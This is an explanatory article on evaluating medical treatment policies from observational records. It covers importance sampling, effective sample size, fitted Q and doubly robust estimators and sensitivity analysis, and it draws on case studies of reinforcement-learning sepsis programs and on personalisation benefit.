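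The few records that match a policy also tend to be short, because short records are easier to match. In Gottesman and colleagues' intensive care data, an average of 25 out of 3,855 patients had treatment that matched a learned policy at every decision. Their stays averaged about four decisions, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy of always doing what doctors most often did matched only 167 patients.

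Effective sample size measures how much information is left after weighting. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) gives the usual formula:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of records. In the infection example, it is 1,000² / (100 × 5² + 400 × 1.25²) = 320, so the 1,000 records give about as much information as 320 equally weighted ones. In the ten-decision example, 20 records each have a weight of 1,024, so the effective sample size is 20. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) reports an effective sample size of about 94 from 44,894 stroke patients, although each patient went through only two decisions. Doctors in that study rarely chose some of the treatments, which leads to a few very large weights.

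Policies that allow more than one action waste less data. Suppose the new policy takes its preferred action with probability 0.75 rather than every time, while clinicians still took it half the time. Each match multiplies a record's weight by 1.5 and each mismatch by 0.5, so no record drops out. The average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.25 per decision, and after ten decisions the effective sample size is 20,000 / 1.25^10, or about 2,150. Gottesman and colleagues recommend such policies, partly because clinicians could use their judgement to choose among several suggestions. But the estimate applies to the looser policy, and a hospital that later enforced the preferred action every time would need a new estimate.

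A low effective sample size is a clear warning, but a high one can be misleading. Rawat calculated the exact variance of the weights in a simulated programme of home visits to families. It rose from 2.8 after 4 decisions to 5.8 billion after 64. When Rawat instead estimated the variance from 100,000 simulated records, the figure for 64 decisions was lower than the one for 32, which can't be right. Most of the variance came from sequences so rare that none appeared in the sample. The effective sample size misses such sequences too, because it is calculated only from the weights in the sample.

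In simulations, *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) found that ordinary significance tests alone let through too many false improvements when the new policy was very different from the old one, and that a minimum effective sample size was also needed. There is no agreed minimum. Rhee proposes 10% of the records, but derived this threshold from experience with one registry and hasn't tested it elsewhere.

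Per-decision importance sampling saves some information when outcomes arrive along the way. A person's steps at nine in the morning can't depend on a prompt at noon, so there is no reason to discard the morning's steps because the noon decision didn't match. If R_t is the outcome after decision t, and w_{1:t} multiplies only the ratios up to that decision, the estimate is

V(π) ≈ (1/n) Σ_i Σ_t w_{i,1:t} R_{i,t}

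This helps an app that counts steps every half hour, but not at all if the only outcome is whether the patient is alive at the end.

### Predicting outcomes instead of weighting them

Fitted Q evaluation avoids weights. It fits a model that predicts outcomes, and works backward from the last decision:

1. Using all the records, predict the last outcome from the history and the last action. Call this prediction Q_T(h, a).
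2. For each history, average Q_T over the actions the new policy would take there. This gives V_T(h), the outcome to expect if the policy takes over at that point.
3. Go back one decision and predict R_{T−1} + V_T from the history and the action at that point. Repeat until the first decision.
4. Average V_1 over everyone's starting situation.

Fitted Q evaluation resembles the backward induction that finds the best regime, except that it averages over the actions a given policy would take instead of picking the best action. It must also be a separate calculation from the one that produced the policy. Learning programs often predict the value of their own policies. Across about 450 training runs, Rhee found that these predictions were 5 to 131 times as large as the estimates from fitted Q evaluation.

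The method uses every record, including those of patients who departed from the policy early on. If the current measurements contain everything relevant about the past (the Markov assumption), it can in effect join the early part of one patient's record to the later part of another's. However, its estimate depends on the model. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the bias from a poor model is generally hard to measure from the data. Where overlap fails, the model extrapolates from other patients and produces an estimate with no sign that it was extrapolated.

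Rawat's simulation shows how much a good model can gain. In it, families had five possible levels of need, and researchers had 500 records of 64 decisions each. The typical error of each method, as a share of the true value, was:

| Method | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Basic importance sampling | 285% |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 206% |
| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | 29% |
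| Fitted model | 3% |

The model does much better, but it had the right structure and only five situations to learn about. Real patients have hundreds of relevant measurements, and nobody knows the right structure.

The Markov assumption also makes it possible to evaluate an app that makes hundreds of decisions. Rawat describes a reanalysis of the first HeartSteps study, which randomised activity suggestions five times a day for six weeks. The analysts used data from 37 people to compare three policies that nobody had followed: never sending a suggestion, always sending one when the user was available, and sending one only at home or work. The last policy did best, adding an estimated 55 or so steps (22%) over no suggestions in the half hour after each decision. Hidden confounding wasn't a concern because the app had chosen at random, but 37 people were too few to settle which policy was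 better. The confidence interval for the gain just included zero, and the difference between the home-or-work policy and always sending a suggestion could easily be due to chance.

### What "doubly robust" means

The doubly robust estimator starts with the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it. For one decision, it is

V(π) ≈ (1/n) Σ [ V̂(h_i) + w_i (Y_i − Q̂(h_i, a_i)) ]

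Here Q̂ is the predicted outcome for the action the patient got, and V̂ is the predicted outcome under the new policy. If the model is accurate, the errors in the round brackets average to zero. If it isn't, the weighted errors cancel the model's bias.

We can test this on the infection records. Suppose the model ignores severity and predicts that 58% of treated patients recover. Among the 100 treated mild cases, 90 recovered when the model predicted 58, an error of +32. Among the 400 treated severe cases, 200 recovered when the model predicted 232, an error of −32. With the correct weights, the correction is (5 × 32 − 1.25 × 32) / 1,000 = 12 percentage points, which brings the estimate up from 58% to the correct 70%. The other combinations are:

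| | Model uses severity | Model ignores severity |
|---|---|---|
| Weights use severity | 70% | 70% |
| Weights ignore severity | 70% | 58% |

"Doubly robust" means that the estimate is right on average in large samples if either the outcome model or the model of the behaviour policy is right.

Doubly robust estimation does not protect against anything that makes both models wrong. If nobody recorded severity, neither model can use it, and the estimate is 58%. The word "robust" is misleading because the method still needs all three assumptions about the data. It also can't make up for missing overlap. If no severe patient in the records received a treatment, there are no errors to correct the model with.

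It doesn't solve the problem of long sequences either. For several decisions, Jiang and Li apply the correction at each step, working backward:

D_t = V̂(h_t) + ρ_t (R_t + D_{t+1} − Q̂(h_t, a_t))

where ρ_t is the ratio for decision t alone, and D_1, averaged over patients, is the estimate. Good predictions reduce the noise, because the weights then multiply small errors instead of whole outcomes. But Jiang and Li also prove that if the full history may matter, every unbiased estimator has a minimum variance that depends on the squared products of the ratios. Even perfect predictions can't get below it. In Rawat's simulation with 64 decisions, the doubly robust estimate had a typical error of 124%, better than basic importance sampling but far worse than the fitted model alone. Using normalised weights in the correction reduced the error to 21%.

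The correction must also use records that were not used in developing the policy or the prediction model. Jiang and Li therefore split the data into parts, each of which can serve in turn as the test set.

Agreement between several estimators is weak evidence if they share predictions or assumptions, though researchers sometimes treat it as confirmation. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Lee (2026) acknowledges that the doubly robust and fitted Q estimates used the same predictions. The doubly robust correction could add very little independent information because the effective sample was about two patients out of 500. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends treating agreement as a diagnostic, since all the methods may depend on the same false assumption. Disagreement is more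 informative. In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) got opposite answers from different estimators about whether one change improved a language model's treatment choices.

### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Since no test can rule out hidden confounding, analysts can ask how much of it would erase the result. This is called sensitivity analysis.

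Suppose that among patients with similar records, 60% recovered when their treatment happened to match a new policy, and 50% recovered when it didn't. Fitness, which nobody recorded, could explain the whole difference. Suppose fit patients recover 80% of the time and others 40%, whatever the treatment. If half of the patients whose treatment matched the policy are fit, but only a quarter of the rest are, the recovery rates will be 60% and 50% even though following the policy has no effect on recovery.

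In this example, the false gain equals the effect of fitness on recovery multiplied by the difference in the share of fit patients: 40 points × 0.25 = 10 points. If the shares differed by only 10 percentage points, fitness would explain 4 of the 10 points and leave a gain of 6. Clinicians can then discuss whether a difference of 25 percentage points is plausible.

The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017, turns this into a single number. If RR is the ratio of the two recovery rates, then

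E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For recovery rates of 60% and 50%, RR is 1.2 and the E-value is about 1.7. An unrecorded factor could explain the whole gain if it was 1.7 times as common in one group as in the other and made recovery 1.7 times as likely. A factor that is weaker in one respect would have to be stronger in the other. In the infection example, severe illness was recorded, and it was four times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones. Mild cases recovered about twice as often as severe ones. An unrecorded factor of that strength would easily explain a gain with an E-value of 1.7.

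Estimates from long sequences of decisions are more fragile, because a hidden factor can influence every decision and the errors multiply. If the factor made each recorded action 1.2 times as likely as the analyst believes, a record's weight after ten decisions would be wrong by a factor of 1.2^10, or about 6.

A large E-value doesn't rule out other errors, as Rhee shows using the Korean stroke registry. A policy for choosing drugs after a stroke appeared to beat doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), with an E-value of 18. The outcome was mainly a measure of disability three months later, which depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity. When Rhee subtracted the outcome predicted from each patient's condition on admission, the gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

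Both policies start with the same patients, so subtracting a prediction based on their condition at admission should lower both values equally and leave the difference between them unchanged. The difference did change, so either the fitted model had adjusted badly for severity, even though severity was recorded, or training on the corrected outcome had produced a different policy. An E-value covers neither possibility because it concerns only unrecorded factors.

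The E-value of 18 also deserves less weight than it seems to. Rhee's conversion, which the paper describes as non-standard, is based on the gain divided by its standard error, so a tiny gain can get a huge E-value if the estimate is precise enough. This gain was equivalent to only about 0.06 points on a disability scale from 0 to 6.

### Information the policy won't have

Sometimes the records contain a confounder that the policy can't use. A hospital's records may include laboratory results that, for future patients, won't be ready when the decision is made, or the law may forbid a system from considering a patient's income. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) shows how to evaluate policies in this situation.

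Analysts often delete such variables from the training data, since the policy can't use them anyway. But this creates confounding that the records could have removed. "Give everyone the drug" doesn't require knowing how ill a patient is, yet an analyst who deleted severity from the infection records would estimate its value at 58% instead of 70%. The solution is to leave the variable out of the policy but keep it in the model of the behaviour policy:

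ratio = π(a | what the policy will know) / μ(a | everything the clinicians' records contain)

Kim and colleagues combine this ratio with a doubly robust correction. In simulations with five decisions, the usual method produced worse policies as the missing variables became more important, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. The new method's results stayed close to those of a learner that had all the information.

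Even a correctly evaluated policy must make decisions without the missing information when it is in use. Kim and colleagues therefore propose a test of how much value is lost when a variable is missing. They learn one policy with the variable and one without it on half the records, then compare the two on the other half. In a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, knowing the disease subtype clearly improved decisions, while a cognitive test and four biological measurements added almost nothing. However, the test was cautious enough that about 40% of runs ended with no variable selected for collection, even when the subtype cost nothing to obtain.

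These results come entirely from simulations. The method also assumes that the records contain every important confounder, so it can't adjust for factors that nobody recorded.

### Avoiding actions that the data rarely contain

A program that learns from records looks for the action with the highest predicted outcome. Predictions are least reliable for rare actions, so some of these will look excellent by luck. Pessimistic learning lowers the score of each action according to how uncertain its prediction is. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the program maximises

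adjusted outcome = predicted outcome − c × uncertainty

where the uncertainty concerns what will happen to the patient next, and c sets the degree of caution.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 similar patients recovered on a standard drug, and 3 of 4 recovered on a rare one. The raw rates are 60% and 75%. If the program subtracts one standard error from each rate (c = 1), the adjusted rates are about 58% and 53%, so it picks the standard drug. If it subtracts half a standard error (c = 0.5), they are about 59% and 64%, so it picks the rare one. The records can't determine the right value of c, because it depends on how bad a mistake would be.

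Pessimism gives up the chance to discover that an unusual treatment is better. If the rare drug cures 75% of patients, a cautious program won't recommend it, and a hospital that follows the program will never collect the data to find out. Jiang and Li used a simulated driving problem to test a related rule, which adopted a new policy only if the lower end of the policy's estimated range beat current practice. Less caution led to better results when the candidate policies were mostly good, but it made the rule more likely to adopt a bad policy when the researchers deliberately supplied bad candidates.

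In medicine, pessimism seems the better default when the program can't run experiments. Gottesman and colleagues argue that records can't reveal a superb policy that no clinician ever tried, and that a realistic aim is to help clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments". But pessimism guards only against scarce data. If doctors often give a drug to patients who would have recovered anyway, the records will contain many good outcomes with that drug. Because the data are plentiful, the penalty will be small, and the program will strongly recommend the drug.

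### An average over individual recommendations

Even a perfect off-policy estimate is a population average. Javurek, Melnychuk and colleagues (2025), in *An Orthogonal Learner for Individualized Outcomes in Markov Decision Processes*, note that much of this research estimates a single average outcome, while their method predicts outcomes for a given patient state and action. Those predictions are more specific, but each is still an average over everyone with the same recorded state.

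In the infection example, treating everyone would raise recoveries from 640 to 700. Like a trial's average, this gain doesn't show how many people the drug would help and how many it would harm. The value of a policy that tailored the drug to each patient would have the same limitation, because it measures how many people recover, not which of them recovered because of the policy's advice.

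## What went wrong in studies of sepsis treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Researchers have spent about a decade trying to use hospital records to learn better ways of treating it, so it is a good test of how far these records can validate a policy.

Doctors maintain a patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Excess fluid can collect in the tissues and damage the organs, while too little leaves the blood pressure low. Doctors differ widely in how much of each they give, so the records contain many choices to learn from. Intensive care units also record measurements around the clock and which patients died.

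However, almost all of this work has been done only on computers. Frost and colleagues found three human trials among 50 studies, and none of the three concerned sepsis.

### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known system, which recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. The team built it from 17,083 admissions to intensive care at one American teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals.

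The researchers divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps, described the patient at each step with 48 variables, and grouped similar descriptions into a limited number of states. At each step, an AI program chose one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions. It received a reward if the patient survived and a penalty if the patient died, on a scale from −100 to +100.

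The team built 500 versions of the program and kept the one with the best worst-case estimate. At the test hospitals, its estimated value under weighted importance sampling was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' actual treatment. The program generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. It would have kept patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, up from 17%.

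If we ignore any discount for later rewards, a value of 56.9 corresponds to about 22% of patients dying and 84.5 to about 8%. By this estimate, the program would have prevented nearly two thirds of the deaths just by changing the doses of two familiar treatments. The size of that gain was itself a reason to doubt the estimate. Komorowski and colleagues themselves point out that all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had failed.

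Another problem was that few records could match the program's doses throughout. Doctors' fluid doses were close to the program's about 36% of the time, so the fluid and vasopressor doses can't both have been close more often than that. If agreement were independent from one step to the next, the chance of a close match throughout 13 steps would be about 1 in 600,000, and we would expect no such patient among the 79,073. The real number is certainly higher, because the program's dose categories are broad and agreement is most common in patients who need little treatment. But this means the estimate relies heavily on patients who weren't very ill.

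Jeter (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, questioned the result and complained that researchers were applying machine learning to health care "with relatively little oversight". A month later the program's creators, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They gave more detail on their methods and explained that they were trying to bridge two very different communities, intensive care and machine learning. The detail was useful, but it couldn't settle whether the program would save lives. They had already written in the original paper that this would need clinical trials.

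### Bad policies that pass the same tests

Three of the AI Clinician's creators contributed to the most instructive criticism. They worked with Gottesman and colleagues, who trained a similar program on 19,275 sepsis patients and then applied the usual tests to some deliberately bad policies.

One of these policies was to never give fluids or vasopressors. Under one version of weighted importance sampling, it appeared to do better than both the doctors and the learned policy. Only patients who received neither treatment had records that matched it throughout, and they were less ill to begin with. The method gave all the weight to these patients and so predicted few deaths.

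Another common test compares the dose each patient got with the dose the program would have given. If deaths are lowest where the two doses agree and rise as the difference grows, the graph is U-shaped, and researchers take this as a sign that the program's doses are best. Komorowski and colleagues presented such graphs for the AI Clinician. But Gottesman and colleagues also got U-shaped graphs for random doses and for no treatment. For vasopressors, they couldn't tell the three curves apart.

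Sicker patients get larger doses, so under a policy of never treating, the patients whose dose agrees with the policy are those who got nothing, and the patients whose doses differ most from it are the sickest. The graph for the learned policy looks much the same because most of the doses it can recommend are tiny compared with the largest doses in the records, so a patient whose dose was close to the recommendation had usually received very little.

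Alarmingly, the learned policy also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had been treated aggressively, and many had died, so the program estimated that minimal treatment, which doctors hardly ever tried, might be better. In another experiment, the program could decide only when to put a patient on a ventilator, and it did so much more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more help, but ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. The excess disappeared when the researchers let it choose fluids and vasopressors too.

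Even the policy's individual recommendations were unstable. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups with a standard method that starts from random positions, then repeated the sorting from different positions. The resulting policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%. An average across patients can stay about the same while the advice to most of them changes, so estimating the average would not reveal this problem.

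*Position* (2024) later reported that rankings of whole methods were unstable as well. In more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset, the results changed significantly with the measure of success and with how the researchers set up the problem. In some cases, random treatment scored better than the learning programs.

### When to start vasopressin

A more recent study, OVISS, avoided several of these weaknesses by addressing a narrower question. Doctors treating septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may later add a second, vasopressin. Trials provide little evidence on when to add it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a program to decide each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin.

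The team trained the program on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then evaluated it on 628 other patients from those hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. The program recommended vasopressin for 87% of the patients from the other hospitals, while doctors gave it to 31%. It also recommended starting the drug slightly earlier than doctors did, and when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine.

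The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when the doctors' decision matched the program's than when it didn't (odds ratio 0.81, confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). This figure compares odds hour by hour, adjusted for recorded differences between patients, so it doesn't mean the program would prevent 19% of deaths.

The result is also observational, because nobody randomised patients to follow the program. Doctors decided who got vasopressin, and they may have had reasons missing from the records. For instance, the records didn't show where the infection was or when doctors dealt with its source, such as by draining an abscess.

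Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value of 1.46, so a fairly weak unrecorded factor could explain the whole difference. An even weaker one, with a strength of about 1.27, could move the end of the confidence interval to "no difference". Such a factor is easy to imagine in sepsis, where doctors constantly respond to how ill a patient looks.

The team also ran two checks that should find no link if the method is sound. The first replaced death with a meaningless outcome, whether the patient died in an odd or an even hour, and found no clear link with following the program. But a badly confounded study could also pass this check, because an unrecorded difference in severity would make some patients more likely to die without making them more likely to die in an odd hour. The second check replaced the program with a fixed rule of starting vasopressin two hours after shock began. This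 rule had no clear link with deaths either, which is somewhat more informative.

A second reason for caution is that the odds of needing a machine to do the kidneys' work were 53% lower when doctors' decisions matched the program's. *OVISS*, an appraisal on The Bottom Line, a website that reviews intensive care studies, reports that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths and little improvement in kidney problems. Those trials didn't test this program's timing, so both results can be true, but hidden confounding is at least as good an explanation for such a large difference.

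### A reward that values the wrong things

The result also depended on the researchers' modeling choices. It was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour instead of one-hour steps, or when they weighted every part of the reward equally. When they put slightly less weight on later rewards, the odds ratio moved to 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.11.

According to The Bottom Line, the program earned a reward of 1 point for each hour a patient survived, lost 20 points if the patient died, and gained points for short-term improvements such as a rise in low blood pressure or better organ function. In the appraisal's example, a patient who recovers enough to leave intensive care after 24 hours earns 24 points for survival. A patient who dies after 44 hours earns 44 − 20 = 24 points, so the program treats the two outcomes as equally good.

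The reward affects the evaluation as well as the training. The program scored 31 points higher under weighted importance sampling, but a gain in points is only as meaningful as the reward. Among the 628 California patients, the interval ran from −48 to 129, so the direction of the difference was unclear there. Comparing deaths avoids the problem with the reward because death is an outcome patients and doctors care about, but that comparison is the part of the study most exposed to hidden confounding.

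The Bottom Line's reviewer also questions how the importance weights treat difficult cases. The method gives most weight to patients whose doctors did what the program would have done. Doctors probably differ most from one another and from the program when a case is hard. The estimate may therefore mostly reflect patients for whom the decision was obvious, while a hospital would want help with the hard ones. The reviewer still supports testing such a program on real patients, with a human checking its decisions, as do Kalimouttou and colleagues.

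### Measurements from after the decision

Some errors occur before any learning starts, when researchers turn a hospital record into regular steps. Doctors and nurses act at irregular times, sometimes minutes apart and sometimes hours, but most learning programs expect one description of the patient and one action per step. In 43 of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, researchers forced the data into regular intervals. In sepsis research, the usual interval is four hours.

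The invented record below shows how this can go wrong. Doctors treating septic shock usually try to keep average blood pressure at 65 or above.

| Time | Blood pressure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | 75 | No treatment needed |
| 8:10 | 50 | Pressure falls sharply |
| 8:30 | | Doctor starts a vasopressor |
| 9:30 | 66 | Drug begins to work |
| 11:45 | 76 | Pressure back to normal |

Say the researchers use a window from 8:00 to 12:00 and describe the patient by the last measurement in it. The record then pairs a blood pressure of 76 with the decision to start a vasopressor. But the doctor made that decision when the pressure was 50, and the treatment then raised it to 76.

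A large set of such records will include patients with normal blood pressure who got the drug and did well. The patients with low pressure at the end of the window will mostly be people whom the drug had failed to help or who hadn't received it in time. A program trained on these records may infer that the drug works best in people whose pressure is already normal. At 8:30, when the doctor needs advice about a patient with a pressure of 50, the program may recommend against the drug.

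Frost and colleagues cite recent research showing that this error, called look-ahead bias, is a significant risk when researchers combine measurements and actions from the same time window.

Testing the program on other patients doesn't reveal the error if researchers prepared the test records in the same way. Those records also pair normal blood pressure with starting the drug, and the patients in them tend to do well, so the program's advice looks sensible and its estimated value is high. Importance sampling, fitted models and doubly robust methods all take the description of the patient as given, so none of them can detect that part of it comes from later measurements. Data from another hospital won't reveal the error if the same software prepares it. The error becomes visible only when the program must give advice before the later measurements exist.

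### A remedy that can reverse cause and effect

The recommended solution is to describe the patient using the window before the action. In the example, the program would use the measurements from 4:00 to 8:00 and connect them with the treatment given between 8:00 and 12:00. This keeps information from after the decision out of the description.

But the doctor gave the vasopressor because the patient's blood pressure fell at 8:10, and this solution records that fall as if it came after the drug. The record now shows a patient with a pressure of 75 who gets a vasopressor. The next description gives the average pressure from 8:00 to 12:00, which is 64. The drug therefore appears to have lowered the patient's blood pressure from 75 to 64.

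Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens with insulin in 12,238 intensive care patients in Boston. They identified cases in which staff adjusted the insulin after a glucose reading that was too high or too low. In more than 70% of these cases, the reading and the adjustment fell in the same window, so shifting the windows would reverse their order. This is expected because staff typically responded to a high reading within 14 minutes. If readings occur at random times, a response 14 minutes later falls in the same four-hour window 94% of the time, and shortening the window to one hour only lowers this to 77%.

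Averages also hide dangerous episodes. A patient whose hourly glucose readings are 3, 7, 8 and 8 mmol/L has an average of 6.5, which is normal, even though the first reading is low enough to need immediate treatment. If staff changed the insulin dose twice in those four hours, the program's data contain one change of intermediate size that nobody made.

To find out how much harm this does, Frost and colleagues used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that American regulators accept in place of animal studies for some devices. The simulator let them compare a policy's estimated value with what happens when patients actually follow it, which hospital records can't show. A moderately good program acted as the doctor for 30 virtual patients, adjusting their insulin at irregular intervals of 10 minutes to two hours. The researchers then trained three kinds of learning program on the resulting records,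 once with the original timing and again after converting the data to regular intervals.

When trained on records with the original timing, the two programs designed to improve on the recorded treatment did so. When trained on records grouped into four-hour windows, all three programs did worse than the simulated doctor who had produced the data, and up to 60% worse than programs trained on the original timing. Yet fitted Q evaluation, applied to the windowed records, predicted results 1.5 to 3 times as good as the programs achieved. It was reasonably accurate on records with the original timing, so the main problem was how the researchers had prepared the data.

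We can't assume that sepsis programs perform worse by the same amount, because the simulation was about insulin and its virtual patients were much simpler than real ones. The simulated doctor also acted at random times, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. But the study shows that a standard estimate can favour a policy that makes patients worse off than the treatment the policy was learned from, even without hidden confounding.

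Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the real times of decisions and recording how long each action lasted. In the example, the program would receive a pressure of 50 at 8:30, then the start of the drug, then whatever happened up to the next decision. Mathematical methods for this have existed for years, but only one of the 50 studies explicitly modelled irregular decision times. Recent work still follows the older practice. *Deformed Q-learning for High-Dimensional Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) starts from the AI Clinician's four-hour steps and averages measurements over even longer stages of 12 or 24 hours.

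### What current checks can detect

The better recent studies check their favourable results by testing the policies at other hospitals, examining the importance weights, varying the reward and estimating how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn those results. These checks are useful, but each detects only certain errors.

The effective sample size can show that an estimate depends on very few patients, such as the average of 25 out of 3,855 that Gottesman and colleagues reported, but not whether the records describe those patients correctly. In the blood pressure example, the timing would still be wrong even if the doctors and the program agreed perfectly about when to start the drug.

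Confidence intervals also don't account for confounders missing from the records. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an evaluation of a sepsis program on 6,928 patients whose records the developers had set aside. The researchers used bootstrapping, recalculating the result on each of 10,000 samples redrawn from the same patients. The spread of the results shows how much luck could have affected the estimate, but if the records lack an important confounder, all 10,000 samples lack it too. The study also looked at complex cases separately, which is a sensible response to the worry that importance sampling favours easy ones.

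Testing a policy at other hospitals can reveal that it has learned the peculiarities of one place, but it helps less when doctors everywhere share the same habits. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes one such habit. Doctors often stop vasopressors because a dying patient is moving to comfort care, not because the patient has recovered. The records usually don't include the reason, so a policy that imitates doctors may learn to withdraw the drugs from patients with dangerously low blood pressure. A common measure of such policies is how closely their doses match the doctors', so a policy that copies these withdrawals will score well.

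A program that learns from deaths has a different problem with the same records. Patients in them usually die after doctors stop the drug, so the program may overestimate the benefit of continuing it. Researchers could reduce both errors by recording each patient's goals of care, but this requires new data because unrecorded decisions cannot be calculated from the existing records.

Some teams build a simulator from the records and test the policy in it. *EHR-MPC* (2026) acknowledges that neither simulation nor off-policy evaluation is enough by itself, and suggests that the evidence is stronger when they agree. But their agreement, like agreement between estimators, means little when both use the same records, with the same time windows and missing variables. Frost and colleagues' simulator was more informative because it didn't depend on the records it was used to check.

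Two simpler checks would catch some of the worst mistakes. Researchers can compare the time of each measurement with the time of the action it supposedly led to, which would expose the timing error. They can also show doctors a sample of the cases where the policy departs most from usual care. Doctors would quickly notice if the policy recommended almost no treatment for the sickest patients, but they could not tell from records whether starting vasopressin an hour earlier would save one more patient in fifty.

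Only a trial can answer that question, and for sepsis a trial is possible. Sepsis kills more than 270,000 Americans a year, so there are plenty of patients, and hospitals could randomise them to treatment guided by a program or to usual care. Detecting a fall in the death rate from 40% to 37% would take about 4,100 patients in each group. That would be a large trial, but OVISS alone used the records of more than 14,000 patients.

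## Whether tailoring beats one choice for everyone

A trial that randomises sepsis patients between a program and usual care could show that the program saves lives without showing that tailoring does. The AI Clinician, for example, generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. If that shift is what helps, a hospital could get the benefit by telling its doctors to make the same shift for every patient. To find out whether tailoring is worthwhile, we have to compare the tailored policy with the best single action for everyone.

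The difference between the two is the personalisation benefit. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, define it as

ψ = max_π Σ p(x) r(x, π(x)) − max_a Σ p(x) r(x, a)

Here x is what the system knows about a person, p(x) is the share of people with those traits, and r(x, a) is their average outcome under action a. The first term is the value of the best tailored policy, and the second is the value of the best single action.

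In the walking example, the best tailored policy beats prompting everybody by 50 steps, but only if the app can tell the six people apart. If its records don't distinguish the people whom prompts help from the rest, the benefit is zero. Personalisation benefit therefore depends on what the system records as well as on how people respond.

### When differences between people matter

People can respond very differently to a treatment without giving anyone a reason to tailor it. In Stanford's *Statistical test helps judge the value of personalization* (2026), the computer scientist Emma Brunskill gives the example of job training that helps the young more than the old but raises everyone's wages. Suppose half the applicants are young and half are older, with these invented effects on weekly wages:

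| | Young | Older | Train everyone | Best tailored policy | Personalisation benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | +$40 | +$10 | +$25 | +$25 | $0 |
| The young lose | −$10 | +$40 | +$15 | +$20 | $5 |

In the first row, the effect is four times as large for young people, but both groups should get the training, so tailoring adds nothing. In the second row, training keeps young people from earning while they attend, and a policy that trains only older people gains $5 on average.

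That $5 is half the population multiplied by the $10 that training costs each young person. With two actions, the personalisation benefit is always the share of people for whom the best single action is wrong, multiplied by their average loss from it. Personalisation therefore helps only if effects differ between people, but differing effects alone don't guarantee a benefit. Shchetkina and Berman (2024), in *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?*, reach the same conclusion and describe the necessary pattern as a crossover, where one treatment is better for some people and another is better for others.

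The formula also shows why the benefit is often small. If a drug suits 95% of patients and leaves each of the other 5% ten points worse off, perfect tailoring raises the average by only half a point. The difference may matter a great deal to those patients, but a hospital that looks only at the average may decide tailoring isn't worth its cost.

### When not everyone can be treated

The best single action is the wrong comparison if a health service can't afford to give it to everyone. Imai and Li (2019), in *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules*, instead compare a tailored rule with treating the same share of people at random. If the rule f treats a share p of the population, their measure, the population average prescriptive effect, is

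E[Y(f(X)) − p Y(1) − (1 − p) Y(0)]

Suppose a treatment adds 10 points on average. One rule treats 20% of people, who gain 20 points each, so it raises the population's average by 4 points. Another treats 80%, who gain 9 points each, so it raises the average by 7.2. The second rule has the higher value, but it chooses people badly, because treating a random 80% would raise the average by 8, which is 0.8 points more. Treating a random 20% would raise the average by only 2, so the first rule does 2 points better than chance.

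As *Neyman Meets Causal Machine Learning* (2024) explains, this score measures how well a rule's choices agree with people's true individual effects. It is useful for rationing organs or places on a course, but a positive score doesn't mean that tailoring beats treating everyone. For example, the first rule adds 4 points, while treating everyone would add 10.

Researchers can estimate the measure from a randomised trial by comparing averages, without a model of how outcomes arise. Imai and Li also average the measure over every possible budget to get one score for a rule.

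### The winner's curse

Data can make tailoring look valuable when it isn't. Suppose a clinic sorts its patients into 20 types and wants to choose between exercises A and B for each type. In fact, the two are equally good for everyone. For each type, 25 people have tried A and 25 have tried B, for a total of 1,000 people. Their outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 points.

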